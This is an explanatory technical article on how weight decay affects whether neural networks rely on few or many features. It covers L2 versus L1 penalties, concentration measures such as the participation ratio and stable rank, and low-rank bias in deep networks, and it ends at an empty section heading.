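# How weight decay affects whether a network relies on few features or many

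## Weight decay, features and how concentration is measured

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a class label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. With weight decay, a weight stays large only if these changes keep offsetting the shrinkage. Whoever trains the network chooses the strength of the decay, written λ.

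A common claim is that training with more weight decay leads a network to rely on many features rather than a few influential ones. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the usual reason. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it penalises large weights disproportionately and favours models that distribute weight evenly over more features. An L1 penalty, which grows with each weight's absolute value, instead sets many weights to zero, so the model uses only a small set of features.

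The opposite intuition, that decay concentrates the input in fewer weights, is at least as old. In *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* (1988), Hanson and Pratt described earlier arguments that this would happen because small weights would die away first. They objected that ordinary decay shrinks large and small weights at the same rate, and tested other penalties designed to eliminate whole units. Recent measurements on deep networks also conflict with the textbook claim. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that higher decay lowers the rank of weight matrices (the number of independent directions they use) and that too much decay collapses the weights.

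These accounts can all be right, because whether weight decay produces concentration or spread depends on what one measures. The textbook argument concerns the weights on the inputs of a linear model, and the rank result concerns matrices inside deep networks.

### The update rules

There are two standard ways to apply weight decay. The first is a coupled L2 penalty, the form that Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analysed. It adds half the sum of squared weights, times a strength λ′, to the loss L:

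L(w) + (λ′/2) Σ wᵢ²

The gradient of the added term is λ′w. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate α, which sets the size of each step, so the update becomes

w ← w − α(∇L(w) + λ′w) = (1 − αλ′)w − α∇L(w)

Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly:

w ← (1 − λ)w − α∇L(w)

The two updates are identical when λ = αλ′. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.0005. Weight decay then multiplies every weight by 0.99995 at each step. A weight whose gradient from the data loss stayed at zero would shrink to about 61% of its starting size after 10,000 steps.

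Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that this match between weight decay and an L2 penalty holds for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They also proved that no λ′ produces a match for optimisers that rescale the gradient differently for different weights, as Adam does. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also breaks the equivalence. AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled decay, can therefore treat the same features differently from Adam with an L2 penalty.

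A reported λ is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and the software convention. In the rule above, a λ of 0.01 removes 1% of each weight per step. The PyTorch library's *AdamW* first multiplies λ by the learning rate. With its default settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.01), each step removes only 0.001% of each weight, a thousand times less.

The effect of weight decay on test error depends on the learning rate. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained an image classifier with many combinations of learning rate and penalty strength λ (*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, 2024). The combinations with the lowest test errors had roughly the same product of the two. "High decay" in one experiment may therefore be low decay in another, so the safest comparisons vary λ within a single set-up.

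### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network can use. Researchers count features in at least four ways, and changing the weight decay coefficient λ can raise some of these counts while lowering others.

An input coordinate is one of the numbers fed into the network, such as the brightness of a pixel or a column in a table of patient data. The textbook claim uses "feature" in this sense. In a linear model each coordinate has its own weight, so the size of the weight is a natural measure of importance, but only if the coordinates share a scale. The newer edition of Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives the example of a length converted from metres to millimetres. The weight that makes the same predictions is 1,000 times smaller, and its contribution to the squared penalty is a million times smaller. Analysts usually standardise the inputs first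 for this reason.

A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network for images, a single filter. Experiments on pruning and damage usually use units because they are easy to count and switch off. But training doesn't force each unit to represent a single property.

A direction is a weighted combination of units or inputs, such as a singular vector of a weight matrix. Singular vectors are the perpendicular directions along which a matrix stretches its input, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. Even in a linear model, a count of directions can differ from a count of coordinates. Dive into Deep Learning fits such a model to 300 examples with 200 inputs whose true importance is equal. The squared penalty multiplies the fitted weight along each direction by a factor between zero and one, and the factor is smaller for directions in which the data vary less. With a penalty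 strength λ of one third, these factors add up to about 127, compared with 200 without the penalty, so the model has lost more than a third of its effective directions. But this penalty almost never sets an input's weight to exactly zero, so a count of nonzero coordinates would still be about 200.

A learned concept is a property that a person could name, such as "has fur" or "the two symbols occur equally often". One concept may occupy a single unit, a direction across many units, or several separate places in the network. Concepts can outnumber the available dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Concepts are the hardest of the four to count because someone has to identify them first.

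### Present and relied on

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. To test whether information is present, researchers often train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a property from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). To test whether the network relies on a feature, they remove or alter that feature and measure the change in the network's output or accuracy.

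*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared language models pretrained at different decay strengths. Probes tended to be more accurate on the models with higher decay, at every layer, though the trend was not perfectly regular. Stronger decay therefore made information easier to read out linearly, but this does not show that those models relied on more features, because a probe can pick up information that the later layers ignore.

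Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, tested reliance directly. They trained a 48-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on arithmetic modulo 97. One test copied the activation of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input, from one problem into another. If the output then shifted towards the other problem's answer, that head mattered. A second test skipped the heads of one layer at a time in the finished model. Accuracy fell sharply when the skipped layer was among the first or last 16, but barely changed when it was among the middle 16.

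A reliance score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small transformers that could fit their training task with more than one rule. Some trained without weight decay kept components that implemented a rule based on the first symbol. Those components may make no difference on inputs like those seen in training, but they significantly lowered accuracy on new kinds of input. Removing them and testing only on familiar inputs could therefore lead to a score that marks them as unimportant.

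### Measures of concentration

Suppose each feature has a non-negative importance aᵢ. This might be the size of a weight, or the accuracy lost when the feature is gone. Reliance is concentrated if a few features hold most of the total and spread if many hold similar shares. The participation ratio turns this into an effective count:

PR = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

If four features have importances 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 1, their squares sum to 0.9412. The participation ratio is then 1/0.9412, or about 1.06, so the model in effect uses one feature. If all four importances are 0.25, the squares sum to 0.25 and the ratio is 4.

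Zhang and colleagues report the inverse participation ratio, which is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, applied to squared values. A higher number means more concentration.

They also use the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income inequality. For N features it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2N Σ aᵢ)

It is zero when all importances are equal and approaches one when a single feature out of very many has all the importance. The two measures usually agree on which of two models is more concentrated, but they treat unused features differently.

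| Importances | Participation ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 four times, then 0 four times | 4 | 0.50 |

The last two rows could describe the same network before and after someone adds four units that do nothing. The participation ratio stays at 4, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.5. The participation ratio is therefore easier to interpret when comparing networks of different widths.

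Neither measure changes if every importance shrinks by the same factor. This property is essential because decay makes weights smaller overall. Counting weights below a fixed threshold could make uniform shrinkage look like concentration.

For directions, the usual starting point is the list of singular values σᵢ of a weight matrix. The rank is the number that are not zero. Trained matrices rarely contain exact zeros, so researchers use smoother counts. The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

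stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) plots the stable rank of each layer at four strengths of weight decay. Effective rank is most commonly defined as e raised to the entropy of the singular values, after they are rescaled to sum to one.

These counts can differ a good deal for the same matrix. With singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4, the effective rank is about 3.5 and the stable rank is only 1.33, because the stable rank weights the largest value heavily. The value of a stable rank from one study can't be compared with that of an effective rank from another, though the direction in which each changes with λ may be comparable.

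The last measure is the ablation curve. The experimenter sets units or directions to zero, or to their average value, a few at a time, and plots accuracy against the number removed. If the most important are removed first, a steep early drop indicates that the network relies on few of them, and a slow decline indicates that it relies on many or has spare copies. Hanson and Pratt used a simpler version. They removed hidden units one at a time from a trained network, retested it on the training set and counted as "functional" only the units it needed. On a small spoken-digit task, their exponential penalty cut the average number of functional units from about 17 to 12. Ordinary weight decay uses a different penalty, so this result is not evidence about it.

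### Ten copies of one signal

A network could classify images as bright or dark using one signal, the average brightness of 50 pixels relative to some midpoint. Ten units each hold a copy of this signal. The output adds the ten copies with a weight of 0.1 each, and its sign decides the class.

Each of the ten units supplies a tenth of the output, so reliance is spread evenly across units, with a participation ratio of 10 and a Gini coefficient of zero. But the units have identical incoming weights, so reliance is completely concentrated in one direction. The matrix of those weights has ten identical rows, and its rank and stable rank are both 1. The network has 50 input coordinates and has learned one concept, brightness.

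When ten units carry copies of the same signal, ablating one reduces the output by 10% but doesn't change its sign, so accuracy stays the same. Accuracy drops to chance only when all ten are removed. A test that removed one unit at a time, restoring it before removing the next, would therefore find all ten unnecessary. If the units instead carry ten different signals of equal importance, the participation ratio over units is still 10, but the rank rises to 10 and removing any unit loses some information. A participation ratio over units can't distinguish redundancy from variety without a rank or an ablation curve.

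Trained networks do contain something like these copies. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, found groups of neurons that acted as clones in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Each group carried the relevant information by itself. According to the thesis, this redundancy requires training with weight decay. On that evidence, stronger decay could spread a signal over more units without adding new information. The redundancy also requires that a group of neurons can reach almost zero training error alone. Most networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, do not meet this second condition, so according to the thesis they are not expected to contain clones.

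## Why weight decay shares weight among similar features in a single layer

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class from the total. The last layer of a deep network does the same with the activations of the units before it. In both cases, weight decay evens out the weights on features that carry similar information, so the layer relies more evenly on its input coordinates or units. It also shrinks the weights most along directions in which the data vary little, so the layer relies mainly on fewer directions.

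Here λ is the strength of a coupled L2 penalty, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to decoupled decay at a rescaled strength.

### Copies of the same feature

Suppose n features are exact copies of each other, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on the signal they carry. Only the total affects the predictions, so every split fits the training data equally well. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. If one copy has all the weight, that sum is 1. If each copy has a weight of 1/n, it is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. With ten copies, the even split has a tenth of the penalty, and no other split has a smaller one. Going from one copy to the even split raises the participation ratio over features from 1 to 10.

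The update rule also makes the weights of identical features more equal. These features have identical gradients, so a gradient step changes their weights by the same amount and preserves any difference between them. Decay then multiplies that difference by 1 − αλ at each step, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1% of the initial difference remains after 100,000 steps. Without decay, the difference from random initialization would never disappear.

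An L1 penalty is the same for all of these splits, provided that no two weights have opposite signs. The absolute values add up to 1 whether one copy has all the weight or ten copies have a tenth each. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved both results for regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also observed that L1 tends to select one feature from a highly correlated group, and that the choice is largely arbitrary. Their argument about copies also applies to classifiers, because averaging the copies' weights never changes a prediction.

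Weight decay also penalises a given total weight less when it is spread across copies of a feature. When n copies share a total weight W equally, the penalty is λW²/(2n), the same as for a single feature with weight W and penalty strength λ/n. The copies' weights therefore sum to what one feature would get alone under that weaker penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) says they sum to the weight one feature would get alone, which is exact only if that feature's penalty strength is λ/n. If the penalty halves a lone feature's weight, two copies would together keep two thirds of the unpenalised weight, and ten would keep about 91%. In a network's last layer, decay therefore shrinks a signal less if many units carry it.

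### Correlated and uncorrelated features

Real features are rarely exact copies. For features on a common scale whose weights have the same sign, Zou and Hastie showed that the gap between two weights, divided by the sum of the absolute target values, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ

where ρ is the correlation between the two features. With λ = 1, this limit is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 1 at a correlation of 0.5. Doubling λ halves it. They proved this for the elastic net, which combines an L1 and a squared penalty, but only the strength of the squared part appears in the formula.

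Ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a squared penalty, divides the weights of uncorrelated features on the same scale by the same number, so it doesn't spread weight among them. At λ = 1, weights of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the participation ratio stays at 1.6. The textbook claim that a squared penalty spreads weight over more features therefore depends on the features being correlated.

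### Directions in which the data vary little

The second effect is easier to see in directions than in individual features. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Each has an eigenvalue s, the sum of the squared values of the centred data along it, which is large if the data vary a lot in that direction. Let u be the weight that least squares would give the direction without a penalty. Apart from a constant, the loss along it is

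½s(w − u)² + ½λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s(w − u) + λw = 0, so

w = u × s/(s + λ)

*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) describes this factor as a soft threshold, meaning that directions with s far above λ keep almost all their weight, while those with s far below λ lose almost all of it. The table shows the remaining weights for three directions that each start with a weight of 1.

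| λ | s = 10 | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | Participation ratio over directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.24 |

Sharing among similar features is a special case of this. Take two features with a correlation of 0.9, each scaled so that its squared values sum to 1. The direction in which they rise together has an eigenvalue of 1.9, and the direction in which they differ has one of 0.1. Suppose least squares gives the features weights of 1 and 0. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 shrinks the sum of the weights by 5% and their difference by half, so the weights become 0.725 and 0.225. The weight is now more spread out across features, where the participation ratio rises from 1 to 1.57, but more concentrated across directions, where it falls from 2 to 1.82.

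The factor is exact only for squared loss. Hastie explains that with logistic loss, which is common in classification, the penalty still adds the same curvature in every direction, so it has the most effect where the loss was nearly flat. The penalty also keeps the weights finite when the classes are perfectly separable.

A direction's variance does not determine its usefulness, because a direction that varies little may still be the one that predicts the label on new data. A shortcut with large variance can remain even under strong decay.

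### Directions the training data never reach

Krogh and Hertz analyzed a linear network that learns from targets produced by a "teacher" network of the same form. If there are fewer training examples than inputs, the data don't vary in some directions. The gradient is zero in those directions, so the weights' components along them keep their initial values without decay and shrink exponentially to zero with it. Even an infinitesimal decay therefore selects the weight vector with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among all those that fit the data.

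Krogh and Hertz call this suppressing irrelevant components of the weight vector. In their analysis, "irrelevant" describes only directions in which the training data do not vary. A column of random noise is irrelevant in the ordinary sense, but it varies in the training data, so decay has no special tendency to remove it.

They also found that larger decay helps when the targets are noisy. The λ that works best on average equals the noise variance divided by the teacher's mean squared weight, whatever the eigenvalues are. They then tested decay on NetTalk, a task of learning to pronounce English text, using a network with 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights. A λ of 0.00008 clearly reduced the squared error on new words and reduced the rate of wrong phonemes somewhat less. The test didn't measure how many features the network used.

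Gradient descent on squared loss reaches the smallest-norm solution without weight decay (λ = 0) if all the weights start at zero. Hastie explains that every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so the weights only move along such combinations. Ten copies of a feature would then each end up with a tenth of the weight. A low λ alone therefore doesn't imply that the weight is concentrated on a few features. Unequal starting weights could cause concentration, as could large weights on low-variance directions.

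### When only a few features matter

Sharing weight is a disadvantage if most features are noise. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) pointed out that the squared penalty tends to favour many small weights over a few large ones, even when a few large ones would work well.

Dereziński and Warmuth (2014), in *The limits of squared Euclidean distance regularization*, turned this drawback into a theorem. They filled a large square table with random values of +1 and −1, treated the rows as examples and the columns as features, and used one column as the label. A learner sees m of the d rows and has to predict the label on all of them. The theorem covers any method whose weights are a combination of the training inputs, including gradient descent with or without weight decay. For squared, logistic and hinge loss, the average loss over examples and choices of label column is almost certainly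 at least

0.2 − 4m/d

With 1,000 features, the loss is still at least 0.1 after 25 examples. A simple procedure of discarding every feature that doesn't match a label needs only about ten examples to find the right one, because each example eliminates about half the remaining features.

One explanation is that shrinking an already small weight barely reduces the squared penalty. Reducing a weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers its square by 0.19, but reducing one from 0.1 to zero lowers it by only 0.01. An L1 penalty falls by 0.1 in both cases. In an experiment with 100 features, gradient descent kept many small weights, and the weight on the correct feature grew only in proportion to the number of examples. Adding an L1 penalty made the irrelevant weights disappear sooner.

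The smallest-norm solution can spread weight across many irrelevant features. With 100 features and 50 examples, the correct feature has a weight of about 0.5 on average, and the other 99 typically have weights of around 0.05. The participation ratio is roughly 40, although only one feature matters. A high count of features in use can therefore mean that a model has fitted noise.

Tuning λ doesn't solve the problem, because the squared penalty is rotation invariant. Rotating the data replaces the features with an equal number of perpendicular mixtures of them. The weights (1, 0), rotated by 45 degrees, become about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, while the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. The squared penalty therefore doesn't by itself favour using one feature over using a mixture of two. It favours splitting weight evenly between copies of a feature only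 because the even split makes the same predictions with a shorter weight vector.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty gives the same predictions when the training and test inputs are rotated together. For any algorithm with this property, there is a problem with only one relevant feature where the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to the total number of features. With an L1 penalty, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. Ng also trained both kinds of model on 100 examples, choosing the penalty strength on held-out data. As the number of features rose to 1,000, with only one relevant, the error with the L2 penalty approached 50%, the same as random guessing, while the error with L1 stayed low.

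Dereziński and Warmuth conjectured that extra layers would not help a network trained with gradient descent and weight decay. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) largely confirmed this for gradient descent. The proof requires every input to connect to every unit in the first layer, and the initial weights to come from a distribution with no preferred direction. The result also holds with weight decay, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor preserves the symmetry that the proof uses.

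More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression with noisy labels and more examples than features. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error on every rotated version of the task, and in almost all of those versions the label depends on a mixture of many features. The algorithm therefore can't do especially well on the version with one relevant feature. With a noise variance of 1 and ten times as many examples as features, its error beyond the unavoidable noise is at least about 0.09 when there are many features.

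*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to logistic classification. With d features and m examples, any rotation-invariant algorithm has extra loss at least of order (d − 1)/m. An alternative that writes each weight as the product of two others and stops training early has extra loss of order (r log d)/m when only r features matter. In that model, large weights grow faster than small ones. Deeper networks also multiply weights across layers.

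### Ridge-regularised probes

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, measured the variance effect inside a language model. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and a range of ridge penalties. The penalty applied to the probe's weights and left the language model unchanged. They counted directions, namely the principal components of the 4,096-dimensional activations. The weight on each direction is its covariance with the birth year, divided by

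variance + λ/m

where m is the number of prompts. Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a chance correlation. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to a target with unit variance, sampling noise alone gives it a typical weight of about 1.1. At λ = 10,000 the same direction would have a weight of about 0.0001.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama relied on a probe's direction by copying the activation along that direction from one person's prompt into another's. They then compared the decade of birth Llama predicted with the first person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a penalty of λ = 10,000. But the unpenalised probe predicted birth years with lower error on the data used to fit it.

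Increasing the penalty λ always worsened the probe's fit to the data, but the probe's faithfulness, meaning how well interventions produced the expected change in output, rose and then fell. At very large λ, the weight on each direction becomes proportional to that direction's covariance with the target, so the penalty doesn't simply select the direction with the most variance. The best probe, for example, largely ignored the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction.

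In Llama, the penalty made the probe more concentrated. The unpenalised probe spread most of its squared weight over a long tail of components with little effect on the output. The components that held 95% of the best ridge probe's squared weight held only about 31% of the unpenalised probe's. By contrast, Emneby and colleagues found that the unpenalised probe was already highly concentrated in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process. It had 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance and almost no effect on the output.

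## Why weight decay can leave fewer active units in a deeper network

Weight decay spreads weight evenly over copies of the same feature in a single layer, but in a deeper network it can leave most of the copies unused. This happens because a signal in a deeper network passes through several weights in a row, and its effect on the output depends on their product.

In this section, "features" first means units and chains of units, and later directions in the weight matrices. Unless stated otherwise, λ is again the strength of a coupled L2 penalty.

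### One unit with weights on both sides

A hidden unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles the unit's activation, and halving the outgoing weights cancels this. The network still computes the same function, but the sum of its squared weights changes.

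Suppose a unit's incoming weights w have a norm of 4 and its outgoing weights v have a norm of 1, so the squared norms add up to 17. Halving w and doubling v gives both a norm of 2 and reduces the sum to 8, the smallest that any such rescaling can give. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the incoming and outgoing weights of every such unit must therefore have equal norms. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this the neural balance theorem in *PathProx*. It holds in any architecture for any unit whose activation scales in proportion to its input, including a channel in a convolutional network.

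When the two norms are equal, half the sum of their squares equals their product. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty at the minimum is therefore

λ Σ ‖w‖ ‖v‖

where the sum runs over the units. The product ‖w‖‖v‖ can be called the strength of a unit. The penalty grows in proportion to this strength, as an L1 penalty does, although the optimiser only ever sees squared weights. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, refer to this as the "secret sparsity" of weight decay. They trace an early version of the result to 1998 and say that it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015.

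A penalty of this kind can switch units off. Its slope is λ however weak the unit is, whereas a squared penalty has little effect on small weights. If strengthening a unit from zero reduces the loss at a rate below λ, its best strength is exactly zero.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest case, a network in which each input passes through two weights of its own in sequence. Decay on both weights is equivalent to an L1 penalty on their product. The table compares this penalty with ridge regression for three uncorrelated inputs that would each have a weight of 1 without a penalty. As before, s is the sum of an input's squared values, and λ is 0.5.

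| s | Weight with one layer, s/(s + λ) | Product of weights with two layers, 1 − λ/s or zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Participation ratio | 2.31 | 1.82 |

The two-layer network has dropped the third input, which the one-layer model still uses a little.

Weight decay on two layers does not favour one unit over several weaker copies of it, because one unit of strength 1 has the same penalty as ten identical units of strength 0.1. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, show a small data set with one input and one output for which infinitely many functions minimise the penalty. According to Parhi and Nowak, a network with one input always has a best solution with fewer units than training examples, but the penalty does not guarantee that training will find it. Yang and colleagues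 write that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds such a solution, so they designed an algorithm that sets weak units to zero directly.

### Longer paths

Now suppose that the signal passes through L layers, along a path that shares no weights with any other path. Its strength a is the product of the norms of its weights in each layer. The sum of squares is smallest when these norms are all equal, which makes each of them a to the power 1/L. The path's sum of squared weights is then

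L × a^(2/L)

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) proves an equivalence of this form for networks that add the outputs of many separate ReLU subnetworks. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) derives the same exponent for single weights split into several factors.

Suppose the network needs a total strength of 1 on some signal, and can either use one path or split the strength equally among ten identical paths. With n paths through L layers, the sum of the squared weights is L × n^(1 − 2/L).

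| Layers | One path | Ten paths | Ten paths relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 63 | 6.3 |

With one layer, splitting a total strength of 1 evenly across ten paths gives a tenth of the weight decay penalty of using a single path. With two layers the penalties are equal, and with three or more a single path has the smallest penalty. The participation ratio over paths at the optimum is 10 for one layer and 1 for three. This happens because even weak paths need fairly large weights in a deeper network. A three-layer path of strength 0.1 needs a weight of about 0.46 in each layer, so ten of them need thirty such weights, whose squares sum to about 6.5. A single path of strength 1 needs three weights of 1, whose squares sum to 3.

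The same pattern appears during training. Take identical paths in which every weight of a given path has the same value x, and let g be the rate at which the loss falls as the total strength rises. Gradient descent with small steps changes x at a rate of gx^(L−1) − λx, so the growth of x relative to its current size is

gx^(L−2) − λ

With two layers, the relative growth rate is g − λ for every path, so the ratios between paths stay at their initial values. With three layers it is gx − λ, so stronger paths, which have larger x, grow faster and the gaps widen. The gaps would widen somewhat without decay too, but with squared loss g would then fall to zero once the network had fitted the data, and the paths would stop changing. With decay, g has to stay positive to keep the surviving path from shrinking. When that path stops changing, its gx equals λ. The weaker paths have gx below λ, so they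 continue to shrink towards zero.

This result assumes, among other things, that the paths are separate. In an ordinary network, each unit feeds many units in the next layer, so paths share weights and the formula doesn't apply to them individually. Parhi and Nowak show that the penalty for such a network still contains the unsquared product of norms for each hidden unit, so decay can still switch whole units off. But their analysis doesn't imply that a deep network will keep only one copy of each signal.

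The formula also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. With three or more layers, a path whose weights are all zero gets no gradient from the data, and a path with very small weights gets almost none. Decay can therefore remove a path that would have been useful if it had started with larger weights. Ten paths that start exactly equal would also stay equal, although random initialisation makes such a start very unlikely.

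Finally, the argument applies only if shrinking a network's incoming weights changes the function it computes. Normalisation layers remove much of this effect because they rescale activations to a standard size.

### Units that feed many outputs

A classifier usually has one output per class, and a hidden unit can feed all of them, so the unit's outgoing weights form a vector v with one entry per class. If the incoming weights are rescaled to a norm of 1, the penalty is λ times the sum of ‖v‖ over the hidden units. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso or multi-task lasso, and it removes a unit from all the outputs at once.

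Suppose ten outputs each need a weight of 1 on the same signal. Ten separate units, one for each output, have a total strength of 10. One unit that feeds all ten outputs has a strength of √10, or about 3.2. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, that merging two units lowers the penalised loss if they have sufficiently similar incoming weights and feed different sets of outputs.

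Shenouda and colleagues tested this on 50 two-dimensional inputs, each with three target outputs generated by a random network of five units. They used the Adam optimiser to train networks that started with 150 hidden units for two million steps. The network trained with weight decay ended with 5 active units, all shared by the three outputs, compared with 85 under an L1 penalty on the weights and 130 with no penalty. This reverses the textbook contrast, in which L1 gives sparser solutions than weight decay. The penalties differed in strength (0.000001 for weight decay and 0.000000001 for L1) because the researchers chose the largest value of each at which the network still fitted the data. The task also made a small solution easy to find, since a network of only five units had generated the target outputs.

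Larger networks trained in the usual way keep many more units than they need. Shenouda and colleagues took VGG-19, an image classifier already trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10, and searched for a smaller set of units in its last hidden layer that would give nearly the same outputs. They proved that the number of units needed is at most the rank of the layer's activations times the rank of its outputs. Both ranks were about 10, so the limit was about 100.

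| Network and layer | Units before | Units after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Sum of squared weights before | Sum of squared weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last hidden layer | 512 | 99 | 93.91% | 93.90% | 3,823 | 3,817 |
| AlexNet, last hidden layer | 4,096 | 555 | 72.17% | 72.14% | 1,142 | 961 |

In VGG-19, removing four fifths of the units barely changed the sum of squared weights, so weight decay did little to push training toward removing them. The two-layer formula predicts this for redundant units. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the sum fell by 16%, so ordinary training had stopped well short of the minimum.

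Sharing also changes how evenly each output relies on the units that remain. Suppose a unit's weights to all the other outputs have a norm of c. Adding a weight v to one more output raises the norm to √(c² + v²), an increase of about v²/(2c) when v is small. With c = 1 and v = 0.1, the increase is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for a new unit that feeds only this output. For a single output, the penalty on weights from shared units is therefore close to a squared penalty, which spreads weight among similar features.

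Nakhleh and colleagues showed that when a network has many outputs, the solution for each output approximately minimises a squared penalty over a fixed set of units. For networks with one input and several outputs, they proved that the best function is almost always unique and joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. A network can represent this function with one unit fewer than the number of data points, and every unit contributes to every output, even if the tasks are unrelated. But this is generally not the function that needs the fewest units. Decay can thus reduce the number of units in the whole layer while each output relies on many of those that remain.

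### Fewer directions in deep linear networks

A network can use few units but many directions, or the reverse, so low rank (few directions) needs separate arguments. The clearest results are for deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by a single matrix A, the product of all its weight matrices.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, use the fact that the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce A is

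L × Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

where the sᵢ are the singular values of A. This is the path formula with singular values in place of path strengths. With two layers, the cost is twice the sum of the singular values, which *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) describes as the tightest convex approximation of the rank. As the number of layers grows, the exponent 2/L approaches zero and sᵢ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value. The penalty then comes close to counting directions, as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

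With more than two layers, gradient descent can settle at any of several local minima with different ranks, one of which always has all the weights at zero. Decay that is too strong can lead to a minimum with too few directions to fit the data, while weaker decay may leave more directions than the task needs. Wang and Jacot proved that, with a small enough decay strength λ and learning rate, the randomness of SGD can move the network from a higher rank to a lower one but never back.

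They also noted that the wait for such a jump can be "absurdly large". In one small test, networks had to fill in a missing entry of a 2 × 2 matrix. None of the five three-layer networks dropped to rank one within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, studied the points where gradient descent with weight decay converges, without assuming that they are global optima. At any such point in a deep linear network with a single output, every hidden weight matrix has a rank of at most one. These matrices can still represent any linear function with one output, because such a function needs only one direction. For nonlinear networks, they derived an upper bound on the average stable rank that tightens as λ increases. The bound holds whether or not the network classifies its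 training data well, so low rank alone doesn't show that a network has found the right features.

### Low rank from forgetting old updates

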